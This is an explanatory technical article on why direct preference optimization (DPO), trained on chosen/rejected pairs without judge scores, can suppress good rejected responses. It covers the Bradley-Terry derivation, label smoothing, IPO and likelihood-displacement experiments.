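# Relabeling preference pairs with numerical scores, and how DPO suppresses good responses that were rejected

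## What does DPO learn from a pair of responses, and what does it ignore?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on *preference pairs*, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that approach, developers first train a separate reward model to predict people's preferences, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

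The "chosen" and "rejected" labels show which response won, but not by how much or whether either response was any good. As a result, DPO can lower the probability of a good response merely because it was paired with a slightly better one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this "unlearning" in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*. They propose to fix it by changing the data, writing a numerical quality score into the prompt, and leave the DPO algorithm as it is.

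DPO belongs to post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large bodies of text. Reinforcement learning is becoming the default there. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that the standard rewards now come from automatic checks, such as unit tests for code. They also describe group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as a standard component, which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Preference data are still used for open-ended work that no program can check, such as creative writing, and research on DPO continues. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still call methods like DPO promising and add three new ones.

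### Where the pairs come from

Originally, a developer would give a prompt to a model, sample two responses and ask people which they preferred. People are slow and expensive, so many datasets instead rely on a judge, which is either a language model instructed to grade responses or a reward model that outputs a number. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the judge scores both responses, and the one with the higher score becomes the chosen response while the other becomes the rejected one. The *judge score* is the score of a single response, and the *score gap* is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

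Zhang and colleagues first applied their method to *UltraFeedback*, a dataset in which a judge scores and critiques each response before anyone forms pairs. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each instruction, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, and collected one response from each. GPT-4 then rated the four responses side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also critiqued each response on its own and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. Zhang and colleagues use scores on this 1-to-10 scale.

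One of the instructions asks for the best time to take vitamin D supplements. For instruction-following, Falcon-40B-Instruct's response earned a 3, GPT-4's a 4, and those of Llama 2 70B Chat and UltraLM-13B a 5 each. The grader's comment on the response rated 4 was that it met the instruction almost fully but could have gone into more detail. Now form pairs from these ratings. Next to either response rated 5, GPT-4's response is the rejected one. Next to Falcon's, the very same text is the chosen one. "Rejected" therefore describes a response's position in one comparison and is no verdict on its quality. (The two responses rated 5 make no pair at all, unless someone breaks the tie.)

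Reducing the data to preference pairs discards the critique and the separate ratings for truthfulness and other qualities. More important here, it also discards the score gap and how good the two responses are. Pairs that a judge scored 9 and 8, 9 and 2, and 3 and 2 all enter DPO in the same form. Viano and colleagues argue that DPO therefore lacks the information to determine how it should treat each pair. It makes sense to imitate both responses if both are good, and to forget both if both are poor. Pushing them apart is justified only when one is good and the other is not.

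Standard DPO has no input for numerical scores, so it ignores them even when the dataset includes them. Developers often train on reduced versions of UltraFeedback, and these can still include the scores. Viano and colleagues describe one of these, ultrafeedback_binarized, as a dataset of pairs with ratings from GPT-4.

The numerical scores are less reliable than their precision suggests. Cui and colleagues took 400 comparisons, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from three chat benchmarks, and had three people mark each as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with those of a single annotator 59.7% of the time on average, where guessing would give 33%, and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another no more often, between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time.

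The overall scores may be slightly less reliable than the ratings by aspect. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on each kind, with the same additional data. The two models did about equally well on three of four benchmarks of human preference. On the fourth, WebGPT, a set of comparisons that neither model had trained on, the model trained on overall scores picked the preferred response 62.0% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the model trained on aspect ratings. They suspect that GPT-4 graded less consistently when it scored the responses one at a time. A one-point gap between two overall scores is therefore weak evidence that the higher-scoring response is better. Reducing the scores to a pair doesn't remove this noise, because the pair is labeled the same way whether the order is doubtful or certain.

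Datasets also differ in which model wrote the responses. Responses sampled from the model being trained are *on-policy*, and responses from other models are *off-policy*. Rafailov and colleagues' recipe is on-policy at the start, because both responses come from the model that training starts from. But they expected developers to want to reuse public datasets. When the model that wrote a dataset's responses is not available, they first fine-tune their own starting model on the chosen responses, which brings it closer to the model that wrote them.

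UltraFeedback is off-policy for most models now trained on it. Zhang and colleagues used it to train Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It, neither of which was in the original pool of 17 models. For another experiment, they sampled five fresh responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had a reward model rank them, and trained the same Llama model on the best and the worst. Whether the responses come from the model being trained probably matters for unlearning, because a model loses less by unlearning a good response it would hardly ever have written than one it was likely to write.

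### From a comparison to a loss

DPO is derived algebraically from the older reinforcement learning procedure, and the derivation shows what DPO assumes about preferences. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$. In a preference pair, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser).

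The starting point is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If they differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance.

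In the older procedure, developers fit a reward model $r$ to the pairs by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Cui and colleagues did so with UltraFeedback, but they kept the score gap: they subtracted a rescaled version of it inside the logistic function, so that pairs with a wide gap demanded a wide difference in predicted reward. (Several later methods bring the scores into DPO's own loss in a similar spirit.)

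With a reward in hand, the next step is to train the language model $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The outer $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts, and the inner one is an average over the model's own responses. The *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without that penalty, the model could drift to responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or produce only a few high-reward answers.

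This problem has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, one can rearrange the expression in the outer brackets into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_r)$, where

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best possible model is $\pi_r$ itself. It takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Two responses whose rewards lie close together, relative to $\beta$, keep nearly the odds they had before. The ideal solution, in other words, does no harm to a good runner-up.

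Computing $\pi_r$ directly is out of reach, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could give. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by reading the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Any reward can thus be written in terms of the model that is optimal for it. The first term, with the model in training put in place of $\pi_r$, is the *implicit reward*:

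$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A response's implicit reward is zero if its probability has not changed since training began, positive if it has risen and negative if it has fallen. Because the implicit reward measures change rather than quality, it can be negative for a fluent, correct response.

The last step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Only a difference of rewards appears there, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute from the two models' probabilities alone:

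$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The average is now over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues use the same loss but condition every probability on a score $g$ as well as the prompt $x$; leaving out $g$ gives plain DPO. The plain DPO loss depends only on the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. It includes no judge score and sets no target for either response on its own, and training requires no separate reward model or sampling.

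### What one training step does

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For DPO the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The right-hand factor raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers the probability of the rejected one. The left-hand factor is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales the update for this pair. The weight is large when the model gives the rejected response a higher implicit reward than the chosen one, and it shrinks as the chosen response's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

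On the first step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of one half, whether the judge scored it 9 and 8 or 9 and 2. The weights later differ only because the model separates some pairs more easily than others. When the chosen response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected response's, the weight falls to about 0.12.

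The model may have to change a lot to reach a lead of 2. Zhang and colleagues found that $\beta = 0.01$ worked best overall, and at that value a lead of 2 means that the two log-ratios differ by 200. UltraFeedback's responses average 305 tokens, so the log-probability of each token would typically have to shift by about a third of a unit, up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one. Throughout, DPO treats a pair with a small score gap the same as any other pair on which the model has the same lead.

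The Bradley-Terry model can represent a near-tie as a split vote. Suppose a hundred people compare two responses and 55 prefer the first. A dataset that kept every vote would contain the pair 55 times in one order and 45 times in the other. The loss on those entries would be lowest at a lead of just 0.2, so training would not push the lead beyond that. A judge that scores the same two responses 9 and 8 produces only one entry, with the first response preferred. Widening the lead always lowers the loss on that entry, just as it would if the rejected response had scored 2.

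## Why can DPO push down a good response that was rejected?

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dataset of one prompt and two responses, which a judge scored 9 and 8 and which form a single preference pair. The ideal model according to DPO always gives the response scored 9 and never the one scored 8, even though both are good.

To see why, let $h$ be the chosen response's lead in implicit reward. The loss on the pair is

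$$\ell(h) = -\log\sigma(h) = \log\big(1+e^{-h}\big)$$

and its slope is $-\sigma(-h)$, which is negative for every value of $h$. The loss is 0.69 when there is no lead, 0.13 at a lead of 2 and 0.007 at a lead of 5. It keeps falling but never reaches zero, so no finite lead is the best one. If $y_1$ (scored 9) and $y_2$ (scored 8) are the only possible responses, the lead also determines how often the model gives each:

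$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\; e^{h/\beta}$$

As $h$ grows without limit, the probability of $y_2$ falls to zero. The calculation doesn't use the judge's score of 8 for $y_2$, so training would start from the same weight of one half and proceed identically if the score were 1.

It is less clear that this does harm. If the model initially gives each response half the time, its average score is 8.5, and training raises it to 9. A developer who only wants the highest-scoring response loses nothing here, although Zhang and colleagues worry that the model discards "valuable alternatives". Unlearning makes the model worse only if something else goes wrong, for instance if the label is mistaken or if the probability taken from $y_2$ goes to a response worse than either.

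### One vote or many

The Bradley-Terry model gives a way to calculate how often a label is mistaken. Suppose the true rewards of the two responses differ by 1, so that 73% of people would prefer the better one. If the dataset held a large number of votes on this pair, with a share $p$ of them for $y_1$, the average loss would be

$$L(h) = -p\log\sigma(h) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-h)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(h) - p$. It is zero when $\sigma(h) = p$, so the best lead is

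$$h^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is the log-odds of the vote share. A share of 0.73 gives a best lead of 1, the true difference in rewards. With enough votes, then, DPO would learn the right gap.

A single vote replaces $p$ with either 1 or 0. In 73% of cases, the vote goes to the better response and training pushes the lead up without limit. In the other 27%, it goes to the worse response and training pushes just as hard in the wrong direction. A few more votes don't reliably solve this. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pair on which 80% of people would prefer the same response, so the right lead is about 1.4. If five people vote, all five choose that response about a third of the time, and DPO again has no finite best lead.

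Even mistaken labels don't make training harmful in this two-response example. If one point of judge score equals one unit of true reward, a model that always gave the winner of a single vote would average 8.73 over many such pairs, which is below 9 but above the 8.5 it started with. However, the model loses any sign that the vote was close.

AI judges make the labels even more one-sided. A judge that consistently scores two responses 9 and 8 would label the first as preferred every time, even if 27% of people disagreed. Zhang and colleagues point out that the rejected response may be the one most people prefer. This is probably common among *near-tied pairs*, those with a small score gap, because GPT-4's judgments on UltraFeedback-style comparisons often differ from people's.

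The older reinforcement learning procedure fits its reward model with the same logistic loss, so one-sided labels push its rewards apart too. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is smaller in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which limits how closely it fits the data. The rewards then stay finite, so the KL penalty can keep the language model near the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to regularize.

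Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested their argument on toy problems with three possible responses, here called A, B and C. In one, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. They trained for 18,000 steps at several strengths of the KL penalty and repeated each run ten times. DPO always produced a model that gave only A. B disappeared even though it had beaten C, so DPO can suppress a good response even when it is chosen in another pair. They also found that DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero, whatever the strength of the penalty. They expect this to be common in real data, where many responses appear only once or a few times.

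Unlike these toy models, language models share parameters across responses, which can turn single votes into something closer to a vote share. Suppose that in thousands of near-tied pairs, only one response ends with a short summary, and that response gets 73% of the votes. A model that could learn only one general preference for summaries would settle at a lead of about 1, where the votes on different pairs balance out. A model that can memorize each pair can widen every lead separately. If the labels come from a judge that always favors summaries, there are no opposing votes to limit the lead.

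Real language models lie somewhere in between. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes that a model's implicit rewards can represent only a subset of all possible reward functions. The idealized calculation therefore shows which way a pair pushes the model, but the other pairs also affect where the model ends up.

### Where the lost probability goes

If only two responses were possible, any probability $y_2$ lost would go to $y_1$. But a language model can produce a vast number of other responses, and the DPO loss does not determine which of them gain probability.

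Suppose the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.4 each, and the remaining 0.2 goes to a third response that is not in the dataset. Here are two models that training could produce:

| | $y_1$ (scored 9) | $y_2$ (scored 8) | Response outside the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Trained model 1 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.0991 |
| Trained model 2 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.98999 |

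In both trained models, $y_1$ is a thousand times as probable as $y_2$, so both have the same DPO loss. But model 2 hardly ever gives either of the good responses. If the third response is poor, training has made model 2 much worse, but the DPO loss doesn't measure this.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. A model then minimizes the DPO loss if it gives every rejected response a probability of zero and every chosen response a probability above zero, however small. Such a model can give nearly all the probability to responses that never appeared in the data. They consider these assumptions more realistic than they look, because most datasets have only one or a few labels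 per pair and language models have far more parameters than there are pairs.

In a related proof, *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that the KL divergence between the reference model and a DPO-trained model can be arbitrarily large even when the trained model's implicit reward is correct for every response but one. A very large error on that one response is enough, because it draws probability away from all the others.

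This makes it clearer how unlearning can do harm. Taking probability from the response scored 8 is harmless if it goes to the one scored 9, but not if it goes to a response that neither the judge nor anyone else has looked at. The chosen response can lose probability too, which researchers call *likelihood displacement*. Because the model uses the same parameters to produce different responses, pushing one down can also make it less likely to write other good responses that resemble it. This matters more than losing the exact text, since a model would almost never repeat a 305-token response word for word.

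### Poor responses that win

The opposite error is to reinforce a poor response because it beat a worse one. For this, Zhang and colleagues use three responses to the same prompt, which a judge scored 9, 1 and 0. The dataset has two pairs: $y_1$ (scored 9) beats $y_3$ (scored 0), and $y_2$ (scored 1) also beats $y_3$. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_3)\big) - \log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_3)\big)$$

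Both terms fall as $y_3$ becomes less probable relative to the other response, so the probability of $y_3$ goes to zero. But no term compares $y_1$ with $y_2$. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ideal model can give $y_2$ with any probability $a$ between 0 and 1, and $y_1$ with probability $1-a$. A model that almost always gives a response scored 1 would be as good a solution as a model that almost always gives one scored 9.

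Training does settle on some value of $a$, and we can work out which in the simplest case, where the model again has a separate parameter for each response. Both pairs start with the same gradient weight, and each winner has one victory over the same loser, so training increases the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ by the same factor at every step, and the ratio between them never changes. If the reference model gave $y_2$ four times as often as $y_1$, the trained model will too. With $y_3$ gone, it will give $y_2$, the response scored 1, 80% of the time. The model has learned that $y_3$ is the worst response, but nothing about the much larger difference between $y_1$ and $y_2$.

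Adding the missing pair, $y_1$ against $y_2$, would fix this example. That is possible with UltraFeedback, which has four scored responses per instruction, but not with a dataset that has only two responses per prompt. There, the same problem arises across prompts. DPO initially pushes up a response scored 3 that was preferred to a 2 on one prompt as strongly as a response scored 9 that was preferred to an 8 on another.

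The loss only rewards making $y_2$ more probable relative to $y_3$, which is right, since a response scored 1 is better than one scored 0. "Reinforced" is therefore slightly too strong, because the probability of $y_2$ can even fall if other responses are available. But the model may learn from many such pairs to write like the poor winners, when it would do better to move away from both responses.

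### Top-scoring responses are rare

Zhang and colleagues' third complaint is that few responses in the data receive the highest score. Suppose only 3 of every 100 pairs have a chosen response scored 10. DPO trains the model to favor those responses, but doesn't distinguish them from chosen responses scored 6 or 7. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model therefore fails to learn what sets the best responses apart and cannot generalize to them.

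This complaint is weaker than the other two. The algebra shows that DPO ignores the scores, but it doesn't show that a model needs them to produce excellent responses. If a 6 beats a 5 because it is more accurate, and an 8 beats a 7 for the same reason, both pairs teach the model to be more accurate, and it may go on to write something better than anything in the dataset. Experiments are needed to find out whether scores in the prompt help a model do this.

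### What limits the lead in practice

Training runs are finite, so no real model reaches an infinite lead. The gradient weight also shrinks as the lead grows, which slows training. For a single pair in the two-response example, with small steps of a fixed size, the number of steps needed to reach a lead of $h$ is proportional to $h + e^h - 1$. Reaching a lead of 5 takes about 18 times as many steps as reaching a lead of 2, and reaching a lead of 10 takes about 2,600 times as many.

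Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard way to limit overfitting of this kind. The difficulty is that developers stop training on all pairs at once. Fisch and colleagues studied this in a simplified model that ignores word order and only counts words. When the two responses in a pair were similar, the probability of the chosen response deteriorated faster. A developer would then have to choose between stopping early, before the model has learned much from pairs of distinct responses, and stopping late, after it has degraded on the similar ones. (Similar wording is not the same as similar quality, though. Two responses scored 9 and 8 may have few words in common.)

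With one-sided labels, Fisch and colleagues show, the KL coefficient $\beta$ can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but cannot change where training is heading. It does affect how much damage a given lead does. In the two-response example, a lead of 1 multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen response by $e^{1/\beta}$:

- At $\beta = 1$, the factor is 2.7.
- At $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 22,000.
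- At $\beta = 0.01$, the value Zhang and colleagues use, it is about $10^{43}$.

This complicates their diagnosis. Even if DPO were trained with the true reward gap, and that gap were exactly 1, the ideal solution at $\beta = 0.01$ would still multiply the odds by $10^{43}$, leaving the response scored 8 with almost no probability. Some of the unlearning in the toy example therefore comes from a weak penalty and would occur even with the score gap included in training.

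According to *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), DPO needs a large $\beta$ to avoid overfitting, but a large $\beta$ introduces a high bias, keeping the model close to the reference model even where it should change. DPO also applies the same $\beta$ to every pair, good or bad. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) finds that existing DPO methods face unavoidable trade-offs in how they regularize low- and high-quality responses.

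*Label smoothing* is the most direct limit. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in 2023, treats each label as if it had some chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong:

$$\ell_\varepsilon(h) = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(h) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-h)$$

This is the loss for many votes, with $1-\varepsilon$ in place of the vote share. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the loss is lowest when the lead is the log-odds of 0.7, or about 0.85. Above that, the gradient changes sign and training raises the rejected response's probability relative to the chosen one's.

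Zhang and colleagues used smoothing of 0.3 in some of their experiments because it improved results for both plain DPO and their method. They used it for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It on UltraFeedback and for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses, but not for the other models. Their claim that the optimal model gives one response with certainty therefore does not hold for the runs with smoothing.

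The finite optimum is still extreme in the two-response example. At $\beta = 0.01$, a lead of 0.85 multiplies the odds by more than $10^{36}$. The change per token is much smaller. Spread evenly over two responses of 305 tokens each, it would raise each token's log-probability by about 0.14 in the chosen response and lower it by the same amount in the rejected one.

Smoothing also doesn't fix the original problem, because the best lead is still the same for every pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose an alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, but it has the same problem. The table compares the best lead under each method for two pairs, treating each pair separately. The last row assumes that one point of judge score equals one unit of true reward.

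| Training signal | Best lead for 9 against 8 | Best lead for 9 against 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one label | No limit | No limit |
| DPO, one label, smoothing of 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| IPO, one label | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DPO, many votes | 1 | 8 |

Only the many votes show whether a win was narrow or wide. Smoothing of 0.3 happens to suit the near-tied pair quite well, but it also limits how far the model separates the responses in the pair where a wider separation is justified.

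Qwen2-7B-Instruct is also the model on which Zhang and colleagues measured unlearning. If they used the smoothing they report for it, the best lead was finite, so something else lowered the probability of its good rejected responses.

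## Does this happen in trained models?

The claim that DPO "unlearns" good responses first appeared in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), which describes how the company trained a language model with 340 billion parameters. During DPO, its researchers saw the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fall steadily while the gap between them grew, even when the chosen response was good. When they trained for long enough, the model overfitted, and a gain on one benchmark, such as MT-Bench (graded conversations), usually came with a loss on another, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions that test knowledge).

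NVIDIA also noticed that some rejected responses in its data were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, while others were far worse. DPO ignores this difference, and NVIDIA concluded that DPO was overfitting and was unlearning the good rejected responses. NVIDIA then introduced a new loss that includes the score gap. The conclusion is plausible, but it is an inference, because NVIDIA's description of its preference training gives no separate measurement for good rejected responses.

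The published benchmark scores for each training stage show little damage from DPO. The MT-Bench score fell from 7.99 to 7.90, and the other benchmark scores rose by between 0.1 and 0.8 points. But this DPO run had two safeguards. The researchers had added a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen responses, and they had selected pairs whose chosen response was good, so the scores don't measure how much harm plain DPO would have done.

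### A direct test

Zhang and colleagues took the good rejected responses from UltraFeedback's test set, meaning those with a judge score of 5 or more, and calculated their average log-probability under three models: Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the same model after DPO, and the same model after DPO on relabeled data, where each prompt includes a *goal score* for the response to match. Plain DPO lowered the average substantially, while DPO on relabeled data lowered it only slightly.

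Such a fall can still happen with label smoothing, which only limits the chosen response's lead over the rejected one. The model can reach that lead by making the rejected response less likely.

The model didn't train on these pairs, which come from a test set. Their probability fell because training on other pairs changed parameters that all responses share. The model's writing therefore changed in general, and it could have moved away from good answers or only from the way these texts happen to be written.

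The test can't establish that, for three reasons. First, 5 out of 10 is a low threshold. DPO should make a response that scored 5 less likely if it lost to one that scored 9, and the average mixes such cases with near-tied pairs.

Second, Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with low-scoring rejected responses. If the probability of those responses fell by more, DPO was at least partly separating good responses from bad ones. If it fell by the same amount, the model may simply have become less likely to write anything that resembles UltraFeedback's rejected responses. A comparison with the chosen responses would also be useful.

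Third, they don't say which goal score was in the prompt when they tested the relabeled model, and the result means something different in each case. Take a rejected response that the judge scored 6:

- With a goal score of 6, the relabeled training treats this response as the right one to give, so its probability ought to hold up. It would then be no surprise that it did, and this would tell us little about how the model behaves when users ask for its best work.
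- With a goal score of 10, which is what the model gets in normal use, a response scored 6 is not what the prompt asks for. A high probability would show that the model had kept this response available, but also that it was not following the goal score very closely.
- With no goal score, the model would be working with a kind of prompt that it never saw in this training.

Some fall is also unavoidable whenever training changes a model. If the responses are a fair sample from the reference model, the average change in their log-probability is

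$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

which is never positive. Suppose a model gives a good answer and a bad one half the time each, and training raises the share of the good one to 90%. The model has clearly improved, but the average log-probability of its old answers has fallen by 0.51. UltraFeedback's responses come from other models, so the equation doesn't strictly apply to them. Even so, a fall is hard to interpret without a comparison group.

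### When the chosen response falls too

Likelihood displacement is a drop in the probability of the chosen response. It often occurs together with unlearning, but it is a different effect, because unlearning affects good responses that were rejected. The DPO loss allows displacement because it can decrease while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor.

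*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the training loss goes down. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on causes such as the model's limited capacity, or on having many training examples or many tokens per response. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary. They trained three models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters, each on just one prompt with one preference pair. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each response was a single token. The chosen token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every case.

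Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. But the tokens that gained probability were variants of the same word, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front, so the model still agreed with the statement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" had a much worse result. The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

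The explanation lies in how a model represents tokens. Each token $z$ has a vector $W_z$, and the model calculates the token's probability by comparing this vector with another that represents the text so far. Razin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of training, the log-probability of any token outside the pair changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

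plus a term that is the same for all those tokens. A made-up example with two coordinates shows how this can favor the opposite of the chosen answer. Let the first coordinate stand for how negative a word is and the second for how emphatic it is. Put "No" at (1, 0) and "Never" at (1.2, 1), so the difference is (−0.2, −1). "Nope", at (1, 0), then gets a push of −0.2, while "Yes", at (−1, 0), gets a push of +0.2. Both responses in the pair were negative, so subtracting one from the other nearly cancels what they had in common. What remains is mostly a push against emphasis, with a slight push toward "Yes".

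This matters for near-tied pairs. If two responses are good for the same reasons, their difference may contain little of what makes them good.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It uses the vectors $h$ that the model computes at each position in the chosen response ($w$) and the rejected one ($l$):

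$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h^{w}_{k},\; \sum_{k'} h^{l}_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h^{w}_{k} \Big\|^2$$

They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the group with the lowest scores. Two other measures, including how much the wording of the two responses overlapped, did not predict displacement.

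However, the CHES score can't replace the score gap, because it doesn't measure quality. Two responses scored 9 and 8 for quality can have a low CHES score if they are very different, and a good response and a poor one can have a high CHES score. Length also affects the CHES score, and in pairs with high CHES scores the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. The experiment shows that similar pairs cause displacement, but it doesn't show that pairs with nearly equal quality scores do.

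### A falling probability is not always a bad sign

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, examined how displacement depends on where the responses come from. They began with a small neural network that chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four responses were chosen, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the training data. The probability of the chosen responses rose at first and then declined, and the two unseen responses gained the probability that the others lost. The effect was mild when the network was already fairly likely to give both the chosen and the rejected responses, as with on-policy data, and stronger when either kind started out improbable, as with off-policy data.

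Yan and colleagues' explanation is that the gradient for the rejected response explodes as its probability approaches zero, while the gradient for the chosen response vanishes. This is true of gradients with respect to probabilities, but the gradients with respect to log-probabilities are always equal and opposite, and Yan and colleagues also find that the gradients for individual tokens are of similar size. They suggest, more convincingly, that because the two responses often share tokens and patterns, lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one.

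They then trained Baichuan2-33B, a Chinese and English language model, on math problems, using four combinations of sources. The table shows the change in average log-probability per token and the percentage of the trained model's answers to test problems that GPT-4 gave full marks. Before DPO, that percentage was 44.5%.

| Source of chosen response | Source of rejected response | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Full marks after DPO |
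|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model itself | Model itself | −0.0026 | −0.0036 | 47.5% |
| Dataset's solution | Model itself | +0.1580 | −0.0729 | 44.2% |
| Model itself | Older Qwen model | +0.0021 | −0.3129 | 44.5% |
| Dataset's solution | Older Qwen model | +0.0565 | −0.0783 | 46.6% |

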